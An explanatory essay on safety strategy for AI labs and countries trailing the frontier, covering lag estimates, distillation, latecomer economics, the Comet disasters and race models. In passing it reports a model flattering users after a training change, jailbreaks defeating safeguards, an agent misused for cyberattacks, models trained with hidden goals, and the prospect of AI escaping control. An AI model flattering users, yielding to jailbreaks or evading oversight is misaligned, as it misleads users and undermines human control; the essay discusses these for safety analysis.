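# Safety strategy for labs and countries behind the AI frontier

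## Who is behind the frontier, and by how much?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly every other company, and nearly every country, buys those systems, imitates them or lives with their effects. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. Leaders are the companies and countries that build frontier systems. Followers are those that expect to stay behind, whether or not they build their own models. A follower has little say over how a leader trains and tests its systems, but it will be affected if one of them fails or if criminals use one. Safety strategy for followers is about what these companies and governments can usefully do with limited money, staff and influence.

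Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Model weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine a model's answers, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run a model.

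### Leaders and followers

As of December 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models in the United States but are somewhat behind. For these companies, being behind is a commercial position that the next model may change.

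Makers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their origins vary. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips.

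China does not fit the scheme well. Its companies trail the American ones, but it has the engineers, the money and increasingly the hardware to try to catch up, so most writers group it with the United States.

A middle power is a country other than the United States and China with enough wealth, talent or position in the supply chain to affect how AI develops. Chatham House, a British policy institute, concludes that no middle power can feasibly compete with American and Chinese spending. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as a middle power only if it hosts no developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in a Californian law. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models but their estimated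 compute is below the threshold. A government without a frontier developer cannot regulate how frontier models are trained, so it has to work through its market, its regional influence and its rules on use.

Many other countries have no notable AI developer, few chips, and few people who could test a foreign model. They are also often absent when others write the rules. No African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only after it had adopted the text. Yet two of these countries, Kenya and Nigeria, are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample, which is one reason Schwab and colleagues refuse to define middle powers by wealth.

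### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. Measuring it requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

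That figure is generous to followers, because Epoch counted an open model as matching an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Followers with closed models can be nearer the frontier. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored within three points of the best model then on the market.

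An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, the two comparisons largely measure the same companies.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from educational testing known as item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

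pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI placed 35 models on a single scale fitted to their results on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800 points, and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about fourteen times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5, and so roughly eight months behind the frontier.

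DeepSeek's own figures imply a lag of about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not. Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

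The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects a political agenda behind CAISI's estimate and points to an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap between the United States and China has stayed roughly constant rather than widening. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has closed almost completely, although the same chapter warns of growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. The suspicion of bias is reasonable, but CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and developers could not have prepared for its private tests. Its estimate is therefore harder to dismiss than one based on public benchmarks alone.

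Whether a model trails the frontier, and by how much, depends on the task. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces), which Axios reported under the title *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also asked for working attacks on 41 known flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. A lag expressed in months averages over these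 differences between tasks.

Cyber capability matters most for safety here. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind as of October 2026. For overall capabilities, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. It is unclear whether the gap has since grown or shrunk. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese labs could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on copying. The evidence on publicly released models suggests a lag of six to eight months,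 or four on a generous estimate.

All these figures show which older model a follower has matched, but they can't be used to predict when it will match the newest one. UK AISI makes this point about GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever recorded.

The public lag is also shorter than the true one, because leaders keep some models internal for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and its table lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score. If a leader works with a new model for three months before releasing it, a follower seven months behind the public model is ten months behind the frontier. People outside the leading companies don't know how much to add to the public lag, and the amount may vary by model.

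A country without an AI developer of its own may have no lag in access, because its citizens can often pay to use a frontier model on the day of release. But they have no control over the model and can use it only as long as the leading developer and its government permit.

### Why capabilities spread

Training gets cheaper over time because chips deliver more compute per dollar each year and better algorithms need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth as much compute to train as OpenAI's original GPT-4, and it scored about 20 points higher on the index. Running a model of a given capability also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

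Followers also learn from the papers researchers publish and the methods companies describe. Even a product launch without technical details proves that something is possible, so followers don't have to find that out themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. By the end of January 2025, DeepSeek had released a rival, R1, at a far lower price.

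Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. They bring knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed and how a team rescued a training run that was going wrong. Employment contracts can protect documents and code, but they do little to stop researchers from using what they learned.

Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most direct route. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This cheaply gives the follower part of what the leader discovered through expensive trial and error. Whether the leader's safety training also carries over is a separate question. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*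 (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for this purpose. Reuters connects the practice with US limits on chip exports, since a company short of compute has more reason to distill.

What a lag means depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate Chinese capabilities that rest on domestic compute, talent and data from those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, returning staff or espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends heavily on a leader's outputs would slow down too, whereas one with its own sources of progress would catch up, and both could be the same number of months behind today.

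Cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), still the usual starting point on this question, distinguishes an access effect, where more actors can afford to train a model of a given capability, from a performance effect, where every actor gets more capability from the compute it already has. Suppose a leader can afford 100 units of compute and a follower 10, and some capability takes 100 units. If better chips and methods cut the requirement tenfold, the follower can now reach that capability. But the leader can now do with 100 units what would previously have taken 1,000, so it has moved on to new capabilities.

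On this argument, a capability can spread widely while the ranking stays the same. Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the largest investors in compute will usually meet new dangers first, and that governments should prepare for the same dangers to become widely available later. The example also gives a rough check on whether the other channels matter. If efficiency tripled every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to match a given capability, but the measured lags are much shorter. Efficiency may be improving faster than that, but borrowed ideas, staff and distillation probably explain much of the difference.

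### How a constant lag becomes a larger gap

A lag in months says nothing about how much happens in a month. If capability rises at a steady speed, then

capability gap = speed of progress × lag.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it examined as over the two years before. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Assuming the earlier rate was 7 points a year, a follower that stayed six months behind the leader would have gone from 3.5 points short to 7. If progress doubled again, to 28 points a year, the gap would be 14 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026). To stay 3.5 points behind, the follower would have to cut its lag to three months after the first doubling and to about six weeks after the second.

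The lag in months can therefore shrink while the capability gap stays the same or even grows. The midpoint of UK AISI's range for cyber capabilities fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 in 2026. If frontier progress sped up by about 45% over that period, the capability gap did not change. Dividing a gap of 8 points by progress of 14 points a year gives a lag of nearly seven months, which casts some doubt on Epoch's headline figure of four months and is much closer to its stricter estimate. An index point is not a fixed amount of usefulness or danger, so a gap of 7 points may matter much more at one level of the index than at another.

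### Speed of progress and the frontier premium

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) proposes that middle powers base their choices on the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium". The premium is the gap in usefulness between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives available at the same time.

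The premium can be small even when the lag is large. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at list prices. A buyer with only such tasks has no reason to pay for the leading model. The premium was very large for the attacks on browser software that Kimi K3 could not complete. Combining the two variables gives four scenarios, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect the world may move between them. They concede that the variables are linked, because heavy investment in compute can produce both rapid progress and a lasting advantage for the leading country.

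In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Access to compute drives the gains, the laboratories learn to block distillation and guard their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the motive and the means to restrict the best systems, as it briefly did in June 2026, and only some countries have access. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best bet for some middle powers is a position in the supply chain, or another form of interdependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

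Transform or Die is the scenario in which progress is fast and the premium is small. Very capable systems would be cheap and available nearly everywhere within months, so access would no longer be the main worry. A country's success would depend on how quickly its firms and public services could reorganise around each new generation of systems, because competitors abroad would have the same tools. Dangerous capabilities would spread just as quickly, in models whose safeguards any user could remove, and governments would have little time to prepare for them.

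If progress is slow and the premium is large, the result is Tiered Access. The leaders would have something valuable that others lack, but it would change slowly enough for governments to negotiate who gets which version and on what terms. A country's standing with the leader would matter more than its speed. Even a late agreement would be worth having, because the system it covered would still be near the best when the agreement took effect.

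Adopt for Advantage covers the remaining case, slow progress with a small premium. AI would then resemble earlier technologies that most countries bought rather than invented, and the gains would go to the countries that applied it well. A government would have little reason to pay for its own frontier model. It would also have more time than in the other cases to test the AI it imports and correct its own mistakes.

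## Is there a safety advantage in coming second?

Economists have long asked whether latecomers can gain from being late, though they were thinking of growth and profit rather than safety. Any safety advantage for a late AI developer would have to come from the same mechanisms they found, such as borrowing a rival's methods and learning from its mistakes.

### Latecomer countries

The best-known theory of how latecomers develop comes from Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who studied how Europe industrialised. *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) argues that countries that industrialised late often did so at a different speed and by a different route, so Marx's claim that advanced countries show backward ones their own future is a half-truth. Latecomers could import advanced machinery, and they found substitutes for whatever they lacked. As Fishlow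 (2003) summarises it in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, England could rely on free markets, Germany formed large banks to supply scarce capital, and Russia, which was further behind, used the state. The more backward the country, the more it depended on borrowed technology and the harsher the measures it took to hold down consumption and force saving.

Fishlow objects that the theory pays too little attention to who controls the interventionist state and does not treat the many failures of development as central. Lewis (2012), in *Technology and the transformation of the Soviet economy*, warns that a lagging economy can apparently borrow new technology ready-made but cannot automatically absorb it.

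Under the theory, the advantage latecomers have, if any, is that they catch up quickly. For AI safety this is also a drawback, because a country that catches up quickly has less time between seeing a danger abroad and facing it at home.

### Pioneers and followers in business

In the 1980s, business schools taught that the first company in a market would keep its lead. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery examined the evidence in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) and found three ways a pioneer might benefit: it can stay ahead in technology, it can take scarce assets before anyone else, and its customers may find it hard to switch. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

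Followers have advantages of their own. They can free-ride on the pioneer's research and its work in educating buyers, and they can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A change of technology can give them a new way in, and the pioneer may be slow to respond because it has invested in the old product and formed habits around it. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) cites research from 1981 in which imitators duplicated patented innovations for about 65% of the original cost, and did so within four years in 60% of cases. Rivals have also become faster at entering new product markets, taking an average of 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986, compared with nearly 33 years around 1900.

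The most cited evidence against pioneering is *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) by Golder and Tellis. Earlier studies mostly used databases of surviving companies, in which managers reported whether their own firm had been a pioneer. In one such database, managers at 52% of businesses said it had. Golder and Tellis instead looked at what people wrote while each market was forming, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to personal computers, and calculated failure rates and market shares for the 36 categories with enough information. They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand name.

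By that measure, 47% of pioneers had failed. Pioneers' average market share was 10%, against roughly 30% in the older studies, and only 11% still led their markets. Pioneers of durable goods, where technology changed more, failed 67% of the time. Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly. These firms had an average share of 28%, and only 8% had failed. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War.

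The comparison favours early leaders because they have, by definition, already succeeded. The 8% is therefore not the failure rate of followers in general, which the study does not give. The results also depend on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, behind 3M's Thermofax, but Lieberman and Montgomery suggest in their retrospective, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), that Xerox could equally be the pioneer of plain-paper copying. They also report an analysis of 90 published tests, which found that the chance of detecting a first-mover advantage ranged from 8% to 99% depending on the researchers' methods. Leaving out failed firms, the flaw that Golder and Tellis stressed most, made no significant difference.

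Lieberman now thinks that first movers do badly on balance. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), he advises very large companies to be fast followers and doubts that anyone should aim to be a late one. Golder and Tellis attribute the success of early leaders to the large resources they committed, so waiting explains that success at most partly. A pioneer that fails in business loses mainly its own investors' money, whereas a company that fails at safety can harm people who never dealt with it, including its followers and their customers.

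### The Comet

Coming later did affect safety in the case of jet airliners. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. It flew at 35,000 feet or higher, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a much greater pressure difference between inside and outside.

De Havilland tested the cabin more severely than British rules required, at twice its working pressure instead of 1.33 times. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company believed that a cabin which survived this test would not fail in service from metal fatigue, the gradual weakening of metal under repeated loads. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements, and other experts believed it too.

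In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. Investigators blamed the storm. In January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The airline withdrew its Comets, and de Havilland modified the aircraft to address every cause of the crash it could imagine. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that those causes included fatigue of the wing but not of the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March, before anyone knew the cause. Sixteen days later a third Comet fell into the sea near Naples with 21 people on board, and the authorities grounded the fleet.

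Investigators then put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. The fuselage burst at the corner of a squarish hatch window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including its real ones. The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290 flights. In De Havilland's own fatigue test, the fuselage had lasted 16,000 cycles before cracking, against a planned life of 10,000.

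The two results differed because de Havilland had used the same fuselage for its fatigue test and its earlier strength test. The high pressure of the strength test had altered the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No passenger aircraft had been through that process. A rival that copied de Havilland's test programme in 1953 would therefore have copied a fatal error. In 1956 British rules began to require a fatigue test on a cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

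De Havilland published what it had learned and discussed it with British and foreign organisations, which benefited the whole industry, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. Later airliners followed a "fail-safe" philosophy, in which other parts carry the load if one part cracks. It is not clear that Boeing learned this from the Comet. The FAA contrasts the two companies' designs without claiming that one led to the other, and the prototype of Boeing's 707 flew in July 1954, before the inquiry had reported. De Havilland lost its commercial lead. An improved Comet flew the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the 707 followed 22 days later.

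### Seeing the leader's failures first

An AI company that is behind can watch what goes wrong with more capable models before it builds its own. This helps only if the failures become public, someone explains them correctly, and the company's own system is similar enough for the explanations to apply.

One failure in 2025 met these conditions fairly well. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and then published an explanation. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and small-scale trials with users. A few expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included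 no specific test for flattery. Any company that trains on user ratings could learn from this and add such a test with almost no effort.

Flattery was harder to fix. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic found some flattery in every model it examined from either company, except OpenAI's o3. The result shows that a problem can be widely known while most current products still have it, though not that developers ignored OpenAI's explanation of its mistake, since they had finished some of these models before OpenAI gave it.

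Sometimes the follower learns of the danger but cannot use the leader's remedy. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic had detected the activity and banned the accounts. A follower that offers its model only through its own servers can do the same, but one that publishes its weights cannot ban people who run the model themselves. For that follower, the incident is mainly a reason to test more strictly before release.

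Leaders also have reasons to keep failures quiet. Disclosure can embarrass a company, expose it to lawsuits or teach attackers a method. Flattery became public because ordinary users encountered it within days, whereas few outsiders would see a model sabotage an internal experiment. The Comet inquiry had wreckage, a government laboratory and public hearings, so its findings did not depend on what de Havilland chose to publish. Followers in AI mostly depend on what leaders report about themselves. Governments can get better information by requiring incident reports as a condition of selling in their markets, but a follower company has no power to do this.

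Even complete openness would help followers only with failures that the rest of the world survives. When a Comet broke up, the people on board died, but other manufacturers could still study the wreckage. If a frontier system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control and could not be stopped, followers would suffer with everyone else and might never build a later model that applied the lesson. Coming second therefore protects followers more from frequent, limited failures than from the ones that worry safety researchers most.

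### More time before its own systems are dangerous

A follower company can use its lag to hire testers, build evaluations and wait for other people's research. A government can use the time to train officials and write rules for its domestic developers. But the useful interval is shorter than the lag, because a follower can't start work on a particular failure until someone has noticed and understood it:

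time to act = lag − time until the failure is public − time to find its cause.

The follower in the earlier example has a true lag of ten months, three of them before the leader's release. Suppose a serious failure is discovered one month after release, in month four. The Comet fuselage in the tank burst eleven weeks after the Naples crash, and the inquiry reported about ten months after the crash. If the cause of the AI failure takes eleven weeks to find, the follower has about three and a half months to act before its own model is equally capable. If it takes ten months, the explanation arrives four months too late. Boeing, by comparison, had more than four years between the Naples crash and its first transatlantic service.

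A company that is behind can also easily use the extra time for something other than safety, because it loses customers and staff to the leaders and each month of safety work can look like another month of delay. In September 2025 CAISI reported results from testing models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of the US government, and resistance to jailbreaks is only one aspect of safety. Still, jailbreaks were a well-known problem by then, and a follower that had used its extra months to improve safeguards should have done much better.

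A fair test of whether coming second improves safety would compare the safety of a follower's model at release with the safety of the leader's model when the leader reached the same level of capability. Nobody appears to make this comparison regularly, though governments that already test models from both leaders and followers could.

A country that only buys AI does not automatically get time to learn about a model's faults before using it. If its hospitals and ministries adopt a frontier model on the day of release, they encounter its faults at the same time as American users. The country could gain that time by waiting a few months before allowing a new model into critical services, but those services would have to use an older model in the meantime.

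### Stronger models for safety research

A follower may be able to test its newest model with a more capable one, which a leader usually can't do. GPT-5.5 was already out when DeepSeek released V4 Pro, so a developer in DeepSeek's position could in principle use the stronger model to write test cases, read thousands of transcripts and search for hidden faults in its own model.

In July 2025 Anthropic described one form of such help, AI agents that investigate another model for signs of misaligned behaviour. Researchers had trained the target model to have a hidden goal, so they knew the right answer. A single agent found the goal in about 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents are useful as an additional check, but even combined they would have missed the goal more often than not. Models have improved a great deal since, which has probably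 raised the agents' success rate but also made the models they would have to examine more difficult.

The method requires continued access to the stronger model, which its developer or government can withdraw. It also requires people who can tell a real finding from a plausible mistake. The stronger model may have its own faults, and a follower that relied on distillation could have copied the faults it is using the stronger model to find. Using a second model from an unrelated developer and having people check a sample of the results would reduce this risk.

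A leader can use its unreleased models for research before any follower sees them, so followers have no general lead in safety research. They have an advantage only when studying systems weaker than the best model they can use. Those systems include most of what a follower company builds. For a government without its own AI developer, they include the older and open-weight models that its public services run, but not the newest foreign systems, because it has no stronger model to examine them with.

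## Does a follower's own caution make the race less dangerous?

A follower that tests for longer or holds back a risky model makes its own products safer. Its caution may also affect what leaders do, because a leader that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to test less. Researchers study this effect with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In most of their models, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own. The numbers in these models are mostly invented, so the models can show what the danger depends on but not how large it is.

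### Why a small lead is dangerous

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

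A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore cut corners to win whenever

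*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can work this out too, so it lowers its safety to Δ/*e*. If its lead is larger than *e*, it can choose complete safety.

Suppose enmity is 0.8. A leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. With a lead of 0.6, it chooses 0.75 and the chance falls to 25%. If the lead is 0.1 but enmity is halved to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 75%. The follower never wins in these examples, but the leader takes risks because the follower could win.

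The danger also depends on what the teams know and how many there are. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, because no team can tell that it is in a close race. The ranking of the other two cases can change, and when enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

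False information can also do harm. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note that a player that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. A follower that exaggerates its progress can therefore make a leader less careful. This is one reason to want independent estimates of the lag, such as CAISI's.

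### When safer technology raises the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a follower state that gives away good safety research, hoping to reduce the danger, can make the race more dangerous.

In their model, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as a new AI weapon. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. At the top level, a state can deploy the technology without risk. Until then, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at the middle level, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1.

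Safety research makes each deployment less likely to go wrong, but it also makes states more willing to deploy, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In their low-enmity example (*e* = 0.3), one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back, and they deploy only the weaker version if the follower catches up. If research cuts that chance to 16%, both deploy the most powerful version at once. With the example's other probabilities, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Even if research cut the 21% to 5%, the race would be slightly more likely to end in disaster than before the research.

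When enmity is high, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, so making those versions safer reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a result until it would reduce the risk substantially, or work on a less powerful version that states could use instead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder form of risk compensation among companies. In Gan's model, three equal labs divide their compute between capability research, safety and customers while AI increasingly automates AI research. Gan sets the model up so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, they all race faster by spending 75% of their compute on capability research,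 but the risk still falls to 54%.

AI companies already compete to release their strongest models quickly, so most shared safety work probably helps. It could do harm when a leader is holding back a model as too dangerous, because a modest safety improvement might persuade the company to release it.

### The party behind

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead always means more danger, but Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A follower waits if it is far behind or does not much mind losing. A hostile follower with a fair chance of success gambles on its less advanced technology. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so it would take less risk. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

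A follower's enmity toward the leader therefore matters as much as how far behind it is. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might. Most middle powers are closer to the British position.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which earned more right away but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent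 had done so. The effect of being behind was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included first-round choices.

If developers behave the same way, a follower's caution might encourage a leader to be careful. But the players were individuals in a short game, and the setback harmed only the player who took the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a follower's caution can discourage the leader from pausing. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable company is ahead of safety research. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower races to catch up, and the leader slows or pauses if safety is not too far behind. Once they are level, both companies hold back. If the follower slowed down,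 the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up, and so would be less willing to pause. The arrangement works only if the follower stops racing when it catches up. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival draws level, only for both to start racing again, earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed.

A close follower can also make first place less valuable by offering customers a product that is nearly as good. Gan does not model such a follower but does vary the prize for coming first. When the prize falls from half to a quarter of what the labs together stand to gain, the labs in the model cut capability research from 50% to 8% of their compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. This suggests that a close follower is most likely to make the leader cut corners when first place brings a lasting advantage, such as military superiority, and less likely to when customers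 can easily switch. But a follower that publishes its weights also spreads dangerous capabilities.

### Dropping out and promising not to race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader responds only to its nearest rival. Suppose it is 0.1 ahead of the second team in capability and 0.4 ahead of the third, with enmity at 0.8 and everyone's capability known. The leader can raise its safety from 0.125 to 0.5 if the second team drops out, but nothing changes if only the third does. If one Chinese open-weight developer gave up, dozens of others would remain, some about as capable, so its exit would probably achieve little. In Gan's model, where all labs are equal, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%.

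A promise could also help. Armstrong and colleagues do not model one, but its value can be calculated from their scoring rule. Suppose there are two teams, and the follower, which is 0.1 behind, binds itself to keep its safety level at 0.5 or above. The leader can then win with a safety level of almost 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 87.5% to about 40%. The expected value of the race to the follower also rises, from 0.025 to 0.12. But once the leader has raised its safety level, the follower could break the promise, win with a safety level just under 0.5 and gain almost 0.5. The leader can foresee this, so it will respond only to a promise that the follower cannot easily break. A company policy that managers can rewrite would not be enough, and a state would need some way to show that it was keeping its promise.

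Restraint is easier to sustain when companies are open about their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer companies can hide their internal models, the more they gain by racing in secret, because they can build a lead before rivals respond. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once, so they cannot react to what they learn.

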